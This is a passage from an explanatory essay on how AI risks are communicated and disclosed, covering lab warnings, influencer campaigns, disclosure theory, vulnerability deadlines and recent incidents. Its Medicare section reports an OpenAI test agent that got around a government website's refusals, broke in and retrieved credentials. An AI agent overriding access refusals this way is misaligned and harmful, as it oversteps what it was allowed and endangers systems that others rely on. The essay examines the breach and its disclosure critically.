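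A speaker's figure may also take other people's opinions into account. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, while *The Economics of p(doom)* gives about 50%. Hinton explained in 2024 that his own view was above 50%, but that he says 10–20% because some colleagues think the risk is lower. Both figures are therefore defensible, despite the apparent contradiction.

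Surveys have similar problems. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years was 14.4%, but the median was 5%, because a minority gave very high answers. Other participants estimated the chance of such an outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was higher, at 10%, even though this is only one of the ways it could happen.

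*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes the objection that p(doom) is invalid because a probability requires earlier cases. This is too strict, since people sensibly estimate the chances of new events, such as a rocket's first flight. But a rocket engineer can make many forecasts and check how often they were right. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so the precision of a p(doom) of 17% is no reason to trust it.

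The same goes for reassuring numbers. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) looked at a small part of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in all seven together, a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each one (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard when the components involve judgements about the future.

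### Are the warnings marketing?

When a laboratory gives the warning, many people suspect that it has a commercial motive. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company that calls its AI dangerous is also saying that it is powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay for powerful AI.
3. So the warnings make the company money.
4. So we should not believe them.

The first two premises are often true, and some people took OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in for an advertisement.

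The third step depends on what the warning is about. A company may win customers by saying its model is excellent at finding software flaws, but saying it might lose control of the model gives them a reason to stay away. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, is one of the laboratories' fiercest critics. Yet he wrote, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably.

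Warnings can also hurt AI companies politically. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers from both parties have lost patience with AI executives who alternate between promises of prosperity and talk of doom. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about "panic-inducing commentary". The media researcher Johannes Klingebiel told Straight Arrow, for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the industry had brought the backlash against AI on itself by calling its products dangerous. However, a warning that backfired may still have been intended as marketing, because companies often misjudge their publicity.

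The last step is the weakest. A locksmith who says your lock is easy to pick may want to sell you a new one, but the lock may still be easy to pick, so the sensible response is to test it or ask someone else. A commercial motive is a good reason not to take a laboratory's word, but it doesn't weaken evidence from other sources, such as Hugging Face's own records of the break-in.

### The charge of regulatory capture

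Another version of the argument is that the laboratories want favourable rules. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the regulator meant to restrain it. The Townhall opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new airline compete on the main routes.

Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture*. He repeated the charge after Amodei published new proposals on November 30, 2026. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks's reply that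 these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". The full argument would be:

1. Audits and similar requirements cost a small company about as much as a large one.
2. Large laboratories can afford them and small rivals can't.
3. So the rules would protect the large laboratories from competition.
4. So the laboratories are warning about AI in order to get these rules.

If compliance cost $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half.

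But this assumes that the start-up has to comply. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered Sacks in 2025 by supporting simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups. A law could exempt the many small custom models that businesses use, which Sacks worries about. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially downloadable ones. Lawmakers would have to choose between exempting some risky models and burdening some small companies.

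Townhall's column names Meta as the rival with the most to lose because it releases open models. But the same column reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily pay for audits. Rules that restrict open models might hurt Meta, but not because of fixed costs.

The column suggests a good test of the laboratories' motives. In September 2026, Amodei asked for audits but didn't mention product liability, which would make a company pay for the damage its products cause. An audit costs about the same however much harm a product causes, while liability grows with the harm. A laboratory would be harder to accuse of regulatory capture if it supported rules that would hurt it more than its competitors.

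Sacks also objects that the laboratories could slow down without a law. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. But in the same article he argued that China would race ahead if American companies paused, which is one reason the companies give for not stopping alone.

Amodei has since announced that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. The company had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days earlier, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and that the shares rose about 7% that morning. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may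 not have caused the rise. The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a six-week delay is only weak evidence that a company will accept large losses for safety.

People who don't sell AI have also issued warnings, often stronger ones. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that Amodei asks for too little and that AI research should pause as soon as possible. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and sells no models.

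Critics reply that these people aren't independent of the laboratories either. Townhall's column traces money from early Anthropic investors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, to groups that campaign on AI safety. These ties are real, and listeners should know about them. But Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, and that goal is hard to explain as an attempt to make a stake in Anthropic more valuable.

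### Warnings against the speaker's interest

Psychologists have found that people put more trust in speakers who argue against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal had little influence when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but was at least as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued that they should have more. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that students considered a politician's pro-environment speech more sincere and more convincing if they thought he had given it to a pro-business audience.

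The speaker's interest was clear to everyone in these experiments, but people disagree about where AI executives' interests lie. Someone who thinks a warning drives customers away should find it more credible than someone who thinks it is an advertisement. This might help explain why executives' warnings did not convince conservatives in Engagious' dial tests. Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning from an executive, an employee who has resigned and a university professor, and then asking what they think each speaker had to gain.

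### Borrowing a creator's trust

Campaigners can avoid some of this suspicion by finding a messenger people already trust. A Washington Post article from April 2026, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes several attempts. The Frame Fellowship trained experienced online creators for eight weeks, on the condition that 60% of their posts during that time dealt with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

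ControlAI's figures show why campaigners like this approach. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million.

But viewers may assume that a presenter agrees with the sponsor. Green told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted to show his viewers a variety of opinions. A presenter can lose trust for other reasons too. In August 2026, Green apologised for relying too much on ChatGPT after fans accused him of using it for his videos (Rogelberg, 2026, *'I'm mortified': YouTube star Hank Green apologizes for ChatGPT overuse*).

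In a looser programme in July 2026, nearly 60 creators lived rent-free in Berkeley for a month and had to post one video a day, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the cost. The organisers encouraged participants to post about anything they liked, and one said he would welcome videos against taking existential risk seriously. Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of their videos and never saw one that did this. The creators had chosen to come and were living among people who believed in the danger, so nobody had to order them to agree.

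The Center for AI Safety supported a larger campaign, Team Human, which began on October 3, 2026. Creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers asked their followers to sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". That total counts people more than once if they follow several of the creators, and it doesn't measure how many people watched the videos. In its announcement, the center said it would deliver the signatures to legislators but didn't say how many there were or whether the creators had been paid.

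These campaigns have mostly reported view counts, which don't show whether anyone changed their mind. *How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics*, a field experiment by Kirill Chmel, Eunji Kim and colleagues, provides better evidence. It encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024 and paid some of them to keep up with the videos. The paid participants moved towards more liberal positions. Creators who rarely discussed politics seemed more trustworthy, and each of their political videos had a larger effect. This supports recruiting a fashion or science presenter instead of another AI commentator, though months of videos may work much better than one sponsored post.

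### Who paid

Groups that want fewer restrictions on AI use the same methods. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran an eight-week programme for creators in 2026, according to Transformer. Political committees and groups that don't have to name their donors pay marketing agencies to recruit influencers, according to a news report quoted by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). One of these influencers, Uche Madson, told 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. Madson labelled the post as an advertisement but did not disclose who funded it.

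If a label discloses only that a video was sponsored, viewers still need to know who paid, what the sponsor wants and whether it approved the script. The same standard should apply to AI companies and safety groups, because a parent watching a video about AI and children has as much reason to want to know about funding from one as from the other.

News about AI can raise the same question. The Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, also trains journalists and pays for them to work in newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* presents this as donors influencing the news, while Tarbell says neither it nor its donors control what the journalists write. On the industry side, the Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, which it disclosed in its article about the creators. Neither tie shows that a particular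 story is wrong.

In 2020, Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled the research on sponsored content and found that disclosing sponsorship helped people recognise advertising but also made them see the source as less credible. Most of that research concerned commercial brands, so the effect may differ for a warning about AI. Campaigns could test this by randomly varying how fully a video names its sponsor, then asking viewers what they believe and whom they trust.

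## Public disclosure and private coordination

Campaigners who sponsor videos want as many people as possible to see them. But someone who discovers a new danger may have good reason to tell only a few people at first, especially those who can fix it. That person may also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason applies.

### Who hears what, and when

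Anyone disclosing a danger has to decide whom to tell, what to tell them, when, and whether to let each audience know what the others have heard. The last decision is easy to forget. A minister who learns in private that a new AI model can hack into power stations may not know whether the electricity companies have been told too.

These are the most common forms of disclosure:

| Form | Who hears | When | What the audiences know about each other |
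|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nobody outside the organisation | Never, if it works | Outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about |
| Confidential briefing | A chosen few, such as ministers | Now for them, perhaps never for the public | The public often doesn't know that the briefing took place |
| Coordinated disclosure | Those who can fix the problem, then everyone | The public hears after an agreed delay | In the end, everyone knows what the others know |
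| Full publication | Everyone | At once | Everyone knows that the others could have heard |

Real cases often combine public disclosure with private coordination. A company can announce publicly that it has found a danger, send the details only to people who can repair it, and brief a government about the rest.

### Reasons to tell a few people first

Sometimes the truth itself is dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, uses that term for risks that come from spreading true information. He distinguishes several kinds, three of which matter most here. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the software that hospitals use to store patient records:

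- The exact commands for exploiting the flaw are a data hazard, because anyone can copy them.
- The news that such a flaw exists is an idea hazard. A skilled attacker who knows that it can be done may work out the rest.
- If someone published the flaw years ago and nobody noticed, a new article about it is an attention hazard. The article adds no facts, but it tells attackers where to look.

Leaving out technical details therefore removes only part of the risk. Hiding everything can also backfire, because an attempt at secrecy suggests there is something worth finding. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

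Bostrom lists ways information can do harm but does not weigh them against its benefits. Someone who calls a finding an information hazard has given a reason to be careful with it, but still has to show that keeping it quiet would do less harm than publishing it.

Delaying disclosure also gives people time to fix problems, and privacy can make them more candid. A minister may ask a basic question that would look foolish on television, and a company may admit a mistake that would frighten its customers.

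### When anyone can publish

Secrecy lasts only as long as everyone who knows the secret keeps it. Suppose eight well-meaning research groups have each discovered the same dangerous technique, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that publication is safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all eight judge correctly is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so there is about a 57% chance that at least one publishes.

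Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If N groups each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts on it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, that chance is 34% for four groups and 81% for sixteen.

The curse can also prevent good outcomes. If publication would be beneficial but any of the eight groups can veto it, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 57% chance that at least one of them blocks it.

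Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups share their reasoning, vote, or defer to an institution they all accept. In the example, a majority of five would wrongly vote for publication only about 0.04% of the time. A group that can't contact the others can set itself a stricter standard, which should get stricter as the number of groups grows. In one version of their model, a group should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds about half the typical error when two groups could act, and the whole typical error when four could.

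These figures depend on the mistakes being independent. If all eight groups rely on the same flawed report, they will tend to be wrong together. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release falls back to 10%, but the chance of a wrong majority rises to 10%, so a vote no longer helps.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to the study presumably thought it should stay secret. If he had deferred to that majority, the public would not have read it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to defend people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote might include outsiders, many of whom would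 have wanted the leak.

That last reply matters for AI companies. The model assumes everyone wants what is best for society, but the people who know about a company's safety failure usually work there, and many own shares in it. A vote among them would be a poor way to decide whether the public should hear about the failure. The curse is a much better argument against publishing instructions for an attack than against admitting that an attack took place.

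### Reasons to tell everyone

Outsiders can catch mistakes that insiders miss. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* cites an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o that made it flatter its users. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and Transformer suggests outside experts might have caught it. This isn't certain, but adding reviewers with different habits tends to uncover more faults.

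Publication also lets people hold a company to its word. Google had promised the White House it would publish reports on its significant new models, but released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety results. Outsiders could complain because they knew about both the promise and the model. If Google had made the promise in a private meeting, only the people there could have complained.

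People also have some right to know about risks that others impose on them. A patient agrees to the dangers of an operation, but nobody asked the people who live near a chemical plant, or the customers of a bank whose software an AI can break into. Telling them about the risk lets them object, vote or move their money, though it doesn't amount to getting their consent, because most can't opt out.

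Finally, publication can help people act together. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the economist Michael Chwe explains why it matters that people know what others know. Suppose a hundred engineers at an AI company would refuse to work on a dangerous project if most of their colleagues did too, but none wants to refuse alone. A whistleblower sends each engineer a confidential email about the danger. Now they all know about it, but nobody knows whether the others do, so they all keep working. If the whistleblower instead reads the same message aloud at a staff meeting, the danger becomes common knowledge, and each engineer can refuse, knowing that the others heard it too.

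Chwe found evidence of this in television advertising. Apple introduced the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, when viewers could be sure that millions of others were watching too. That was useful because people wanted a computer that others would also buy. Companies selling such products tended to advertise on the most popular programmes and pay more per viewer.

Common knowledge makes it easier for people to take actions they would take only if others joined them, whether or not those actions are wise. Depositors who all read that a bank is in trouble may rush to withdraw their savings and cause it to fail. News of a powerful AI technique could similarly start a race to copy it.

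### Private promises between competitors

The heads of a few AI companies could meet and create common knowledge among themselves without telling the public. Whether they could then agree to slow down depends on what each would gain by cheating.

Suppose each company assigns a value of 6 to everyone slowing down and 3 to everyone racing. If racing while the others slow down is worth only 5, perhaps because an accident would hurt the racer too, each company will keep a promise to slow down if it trusts the others to do the same. If racing alone is worth 10, each company does better by breaking the promise. The companies would then need inspections and penalties, and every serious rival would have to take part.

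Competition law makes such a meeting risky. The US Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who fix prices or agree to produce less usually break the law, whatever their reasons. Courts judge many other agreements by their effects on competition. A joint promise not to train or sell stronger models would reduce what customers can buy, so lawyers have reason to worry about it.

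Saying that the agreement is for safety may not protect it in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as harmful.

Private agreements about technology warrant suspicion. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled by promising not to conspire to delay it. They had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a shared problem, and the public could not easily check its purpose.

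Each AI company can still lawfully decide by itself to delay a model. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that competitors could generally share technical information about cyber threats, as long as they didn't use the exchange to discuss prices or business plans. Competitors can also jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. A public request for rules on the pace of AI development therefore carries much less legal risk than a private agreement to slow down, and a law would also bind companies that hadn't joined the request.

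### Speaking to two audiences at once

A speaker can be more honest in public, where more people are listening, or in private, where there is less need to perform. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when each is true in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*.

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing, binds nobody and can't be verified. In the model, a speaker knows which of two things is true, and two listeners don't. Each listener chooses the action that is best for her given what she believes. The speaker's gains from having the first listener believe the truth rather than the lie are v₁ if the first thing is true and v₂ if the second is. The corresponding gains for the other listener are w₁ and w₂. A negative gain means that the speaker would rather lie to that listener.

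Honest messages are then possible under these conditions:

- in private with the first listener, if v₁ and v₂ are both at least zero
- in private with the second listener, if w₁ and w₂ are both at least zero
- in public, if v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ are both at least zero

For listeners to learn from what a speaker says, the speaker must prefer to tell the truth whatever the truth is. If a company would call its model safe whether or not it is, listeners learn nothing about the model's safety from that claim.

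As an illustration with invented numbers, take two AI laboratories that each know whether their new model is dangerous. The listeners are the government and the public. The table gives what each laboratory gains if they believe the truth instead of the lie:

| Laboratory | Truth about its model | Gain with the government | Gain with the public | Gain with both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dangerous | +2 | −5 | −3 |
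| A | Safe | +1 | +3 | +4 |
| B | Dangerous | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| B | Safe | −1 | +4 | +3 |

Laboratory A wants the government's help in securing a dangerous model and does not want to alarm officials about a safe one, so it can be honest with them in private. But it would lose many customers if the public knew that the model was dangerous. In public it would therefore say "safe" whether or not that was true, and nobody should believe it. Adding the public to the audience destroys the laboratory's credibility with the government, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

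If the lost customers reduced Laboratory A's payoff by only 1 instead of 5, the total for a dangerous model would be +1, and A could be honest in public. Its interest in being truthful with the government would then also keep it truthful with its customers.

Laboratory B hopes for defence contracts, so in private it would tell the government that any model is dangerous. It would tell customers that any model is safe. Neither audience can trust what the laboratory says in private. In public, it has to tell both the same thing, and it does better by telling the truth whether the model is dangerous or safe. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

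Even so, Laboratory B might prefer to say nothing. Suppose that without any news, the government prepares for danger and the public carries on as usual. Then silence gives B 3 instead of 1 if its model is dangerous, and 4 instead of 3 if it is safe. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss who knows which of two employees will be promoted. If both will stay as long as they think they have a chance, the boss may prefer not to tell them. A speaker may benefit from what each audience already believes, which is another reason a public statement might be vague.

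In this model, a speaker who can be honest with each audience separately can always be honest with both together, because adding two non-negative gains can't produce a loss. That doesn't hold in general. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed for three possible truths instead of two and found cases in which both audiences could believe the speaker in private but not in public. The basic idea also has some experimental support. In laboratory games, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding a listener changed what the speaker communicated.

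AI companies face audiences that want to hear different things. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that their businesses would grow while assuring governments that their models were not too risky. OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, and Anthropic advertised new versions of its models that would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often. Both companies addressed both audiences, but with different emphasis.

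Much of what companies say can be checked, or penalized if false, though. A false statement to investors can lead to a lawsuit, and a government can ask for test results. Officials who receive a private warning should therefore ask for evidence before deciding how far to trust the speaker. They should also be careful about insisting that a company repeat everything in public, because a company like Laboratory A might then stop telling them the truth.

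### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades, and many now follow the same compromise. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a date for publication. Project Zero, a security team at Google, normally gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the update. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days.

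The deadline exists because makers can be slow to fix flaws. An unfixed flaw mostly harms customers, while the maker pays for the repair. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that a company was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment once the flaw was public. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. The deadlines may explain the drop, though companies had other reasons to get faster.

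The deadline also limits the researcher. Project Zero can't easily hold back an embarrassing flaw in Google's own products for a year, because its 90-day rule is public. In 2025 it also began to announce, within about a week of reporting each flaw, which company and product were affected and when the deadline would expire. It left out the technical details, so the announcements gave attackers little help.

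Waiting to disclose a software flaw is safe only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. If there is a 1% chance each week that an attacker discovers it, the chance over 13 weeks is about 12%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 5%, the 13-week chance rises to about 49%. As AI gets better at finding flaws, a 90-day wait may protect software makers more than users. But shorter deadlines help only if companies can repair and test their software faster, which AI may also make possible.

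In general, a delay protects the public only when somebody uses the time to make people safer.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available, because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen large companies and organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They were to use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models.

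Anthropic told the public that the model existed and roughly what it could do. It reported the flaws privately to the people who could fix them, and said it could not describe more than 99% of them because they had not yet been repaired. For some, it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the hash, but anyone can check that the two match once Anthropic publishes the document. This lets a company prove later that it didn't make up its claims.

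The announcement was an idea hazard because rival laboratories and hostile governments could learn from it that such a model was possible. Complete silence would have delayed this, but it would also have given the rest of the world less reason to hurry with repairs, and the secret would have been hard to keep once dozens of organisations had the model.

The delay probably protected the public, because a repair by Apple or Microsoft reaches hundreds of millions of people who never had access to the model. It also benefited Anthropic, which got worldwide publicity for a model that few people could test, and its partners, some of the world's richest companies, which got an early look at flaws in their own software. Two of those partners, Amazon and Google, are also investors in Anthropic. A hospital or small software company outside the partnership had to hope that somebody else would find the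 flaws in its software.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the model and published its own results that month, so the public had some way to check the claims without relying on Anthropic alone. A stronger arrangement would have let someone other than Anthropic decide who got access and tied the restriction to a measurable result, such as how many of the reported flaws had been fixed.

Restricted access has since become more common. OpenAI at first limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios. Axios also reports that Anthropic relaxed some safeguards on its later Mythos and Fable models after customers complained that they refused too many requests. Customers who can't do their work have a strong reason to complain, but people the safeguards protected don't know it, so a company can easily hear more about the problems its safeguards cause than about their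 benefits.

### The Medicare portal breach

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model without its usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

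As far as anyone knows, the agent saw no patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". Australians were angrier about how long it took to find out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
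|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 24 | 14 days | OpenAI and, gradually, the Australian government |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had recorded it by August 12. OpenAI later said it spent the following weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

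On September 10, OpenAI emailed a public address where anyone can report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the message about a day and a half later. OpenAI knew how to reach Australian officials directly. Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), has released an earlier email with the subject "Confidential briefing", in which OpenAI told the department about its plans to open an Australian office and invited the minister to comment.

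The 29-day delay is the hardest to defend because the people who could repair the flaw also had to wait to be told. Delaying only the public announcement can be sensible while engineers make repairs. The flaw let the agent send instructions to the server without a password, and Services Australia could still confirm it in mid-September. Anyone else who found it in August could have used it too.

OpenAI's message was still inaccurate after the extra weeks. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By the end of September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

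The delay didn't protect Australians. It let OpenAI put off a difficult conversation for a month, though there is no evidence that this was the reason. OpenAI was searching billions of records for the first time and may have had no procedure for telling a foreign government what it found.

The last 14 days are easier to justify. The government checked and repaired the flaw, closed the portal, and moved its data to a safer system, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). But the government caused some of the delay itself, because the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, a concern about publicity as well as safety.

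Ordinary Australians lost little by hearing two weeks later, since they had no passwords to change or records to check. But they did need to find out eventually, because until Albanese spoke, voters could not ask why OpenAI had taken so long, or why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, which he said an investigation would examine.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Services Australia would have learned about the flaw four weeks earlier under a rule that required a first notice within 24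 hours, followed by corrections.

### Private briefings for legislators

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, tells legislators the same things in private meetings that it says in public. It holds these meetings because legislators are more likely to listen and ask questions in private.

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. About 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI and had mostly used chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. The parliamentarians and their staff appreciated being able to ask "silly questions". One parliamentarian said that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. García Martínez could then ask whether boards always prevent harm. The parliamentarian might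 never have mentioned this belief about boards in a televised debate, and a speech about extinction would not have addressed it.

García Martínez puts little trust in compliments, because parliamentarians are usually polite and won't say that a meeting wasted their time. In Farrell and Gibbons' terms, their praise is cheap talk. ControlAI therefore asks them to publicly support its campaign by signing a statement that AI poses an extinction risk and that the most powerful systems need regulation. Signing can hurt a politician politically, since opponents and voters can see the signature. One in three of the parliamentarians ControlAI met signed.

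Signatures also help create the common knowledge that ControlAI says it wants. Two members of parliament privately worried about superintelligence may each think they are alone. Once both names are on a public list, either can approach the other about a bill. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that the list had 125 names by May 5, 2026, with 93 from Westminster and 32 from the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office.

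These figures come mainly from ControlAI, and they don't show how much the briefings changed anyone's mind. The parliamentarians had agreed to a meeting, so some may have been worried already, and nobody compared them with similar colleagues who weren't briefed. Signing a statement is also much easier than passing a law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, but as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI as ‘toolkit’ developed to support AI* points out, such bills very rarely become law.

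These meetings didn't delay anyone's access to information, so keeping them private did the public little harm. The privacy mainly protected the legislators, who could admit what they didn't know. As with sponsored videos, the public still has an interest in knowing who paid and what they wanted. This includes the technology companies that, García Martínez notes, often lobby the same legislators about the benefits of AI.

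## The encryption warnings of November and December 2026

In December 2026, the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic told the public that AI had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They didn't say which encryption or how serious the weaknesses were. They wanted engineers to act quickly, but it was hard to convey that urgency without helping attackers or alarming everyone else.

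### What encryption does

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. When a customer logs in to a bank, the browser and the bank's computer use mathematics to agree on a key over an open connection. A digital signature confirms that the browser has reached the real bank. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that encryption also protects phone calls, Wi-Fi networks and electricity grids.

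Most of these systems use RSA or elliptic curves, which rely on problems ordinary computers would take far too long to solve. A large quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could solve these problems. The US standards agency NIST has therefore published post-quantum standards, which use different problems and run on ordinary computers. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

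Switching to a new encryption standard protects only what people send afterwards. A foreign agency that copies a ministry's encrypted messages in 2026 can keep them until someone finds a way to break the old encryption, even if the ministry replaces that encryption in 2028. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

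### Two discoveries that people took for one

Anthropic's published results concern lattices, and so the new standards. The unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic concern encryption that people use now. News of the two came out within days of each other:

| Date in 2026 | Lattice results | Weaknesses in encryption now in use |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed | – | OpenAI and Anthropic separately find them and tell the US government |
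| November 16 | Anthropic shares its results with several cryptographers | – |
| November 25–29 | Rumours spread | Rumours spread |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes four papers, and a panel of experts finds no practical danger | – |
| December 2 | – | US agencies announce that the findings exist |
| December 5 | – | OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they made them |

The November 16 date comes from Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. Other researchers heard about the lattice results after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the middle of the month, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

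The computer scientist Scott Aaronson then wrote, on November 25 or 27 (reports differ), that he had "specific information" that the laboratories would soon release a theoretical breakthrough in code-breaking. Freedom Bunker's *Cryptography’s Biggest Names Assemble Code-Break Response Team As Anthropic Engineer Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reports that he said this result would not put systems in use in imminent danger, but that he had heard rumours of others that might. He also thought the laboratories were almost certainly sitting on "bombshells". Aaronson had distinguished the coming result from the rumoured ones, but Mowshowitz thinks much of the early panic came from people misreading him.

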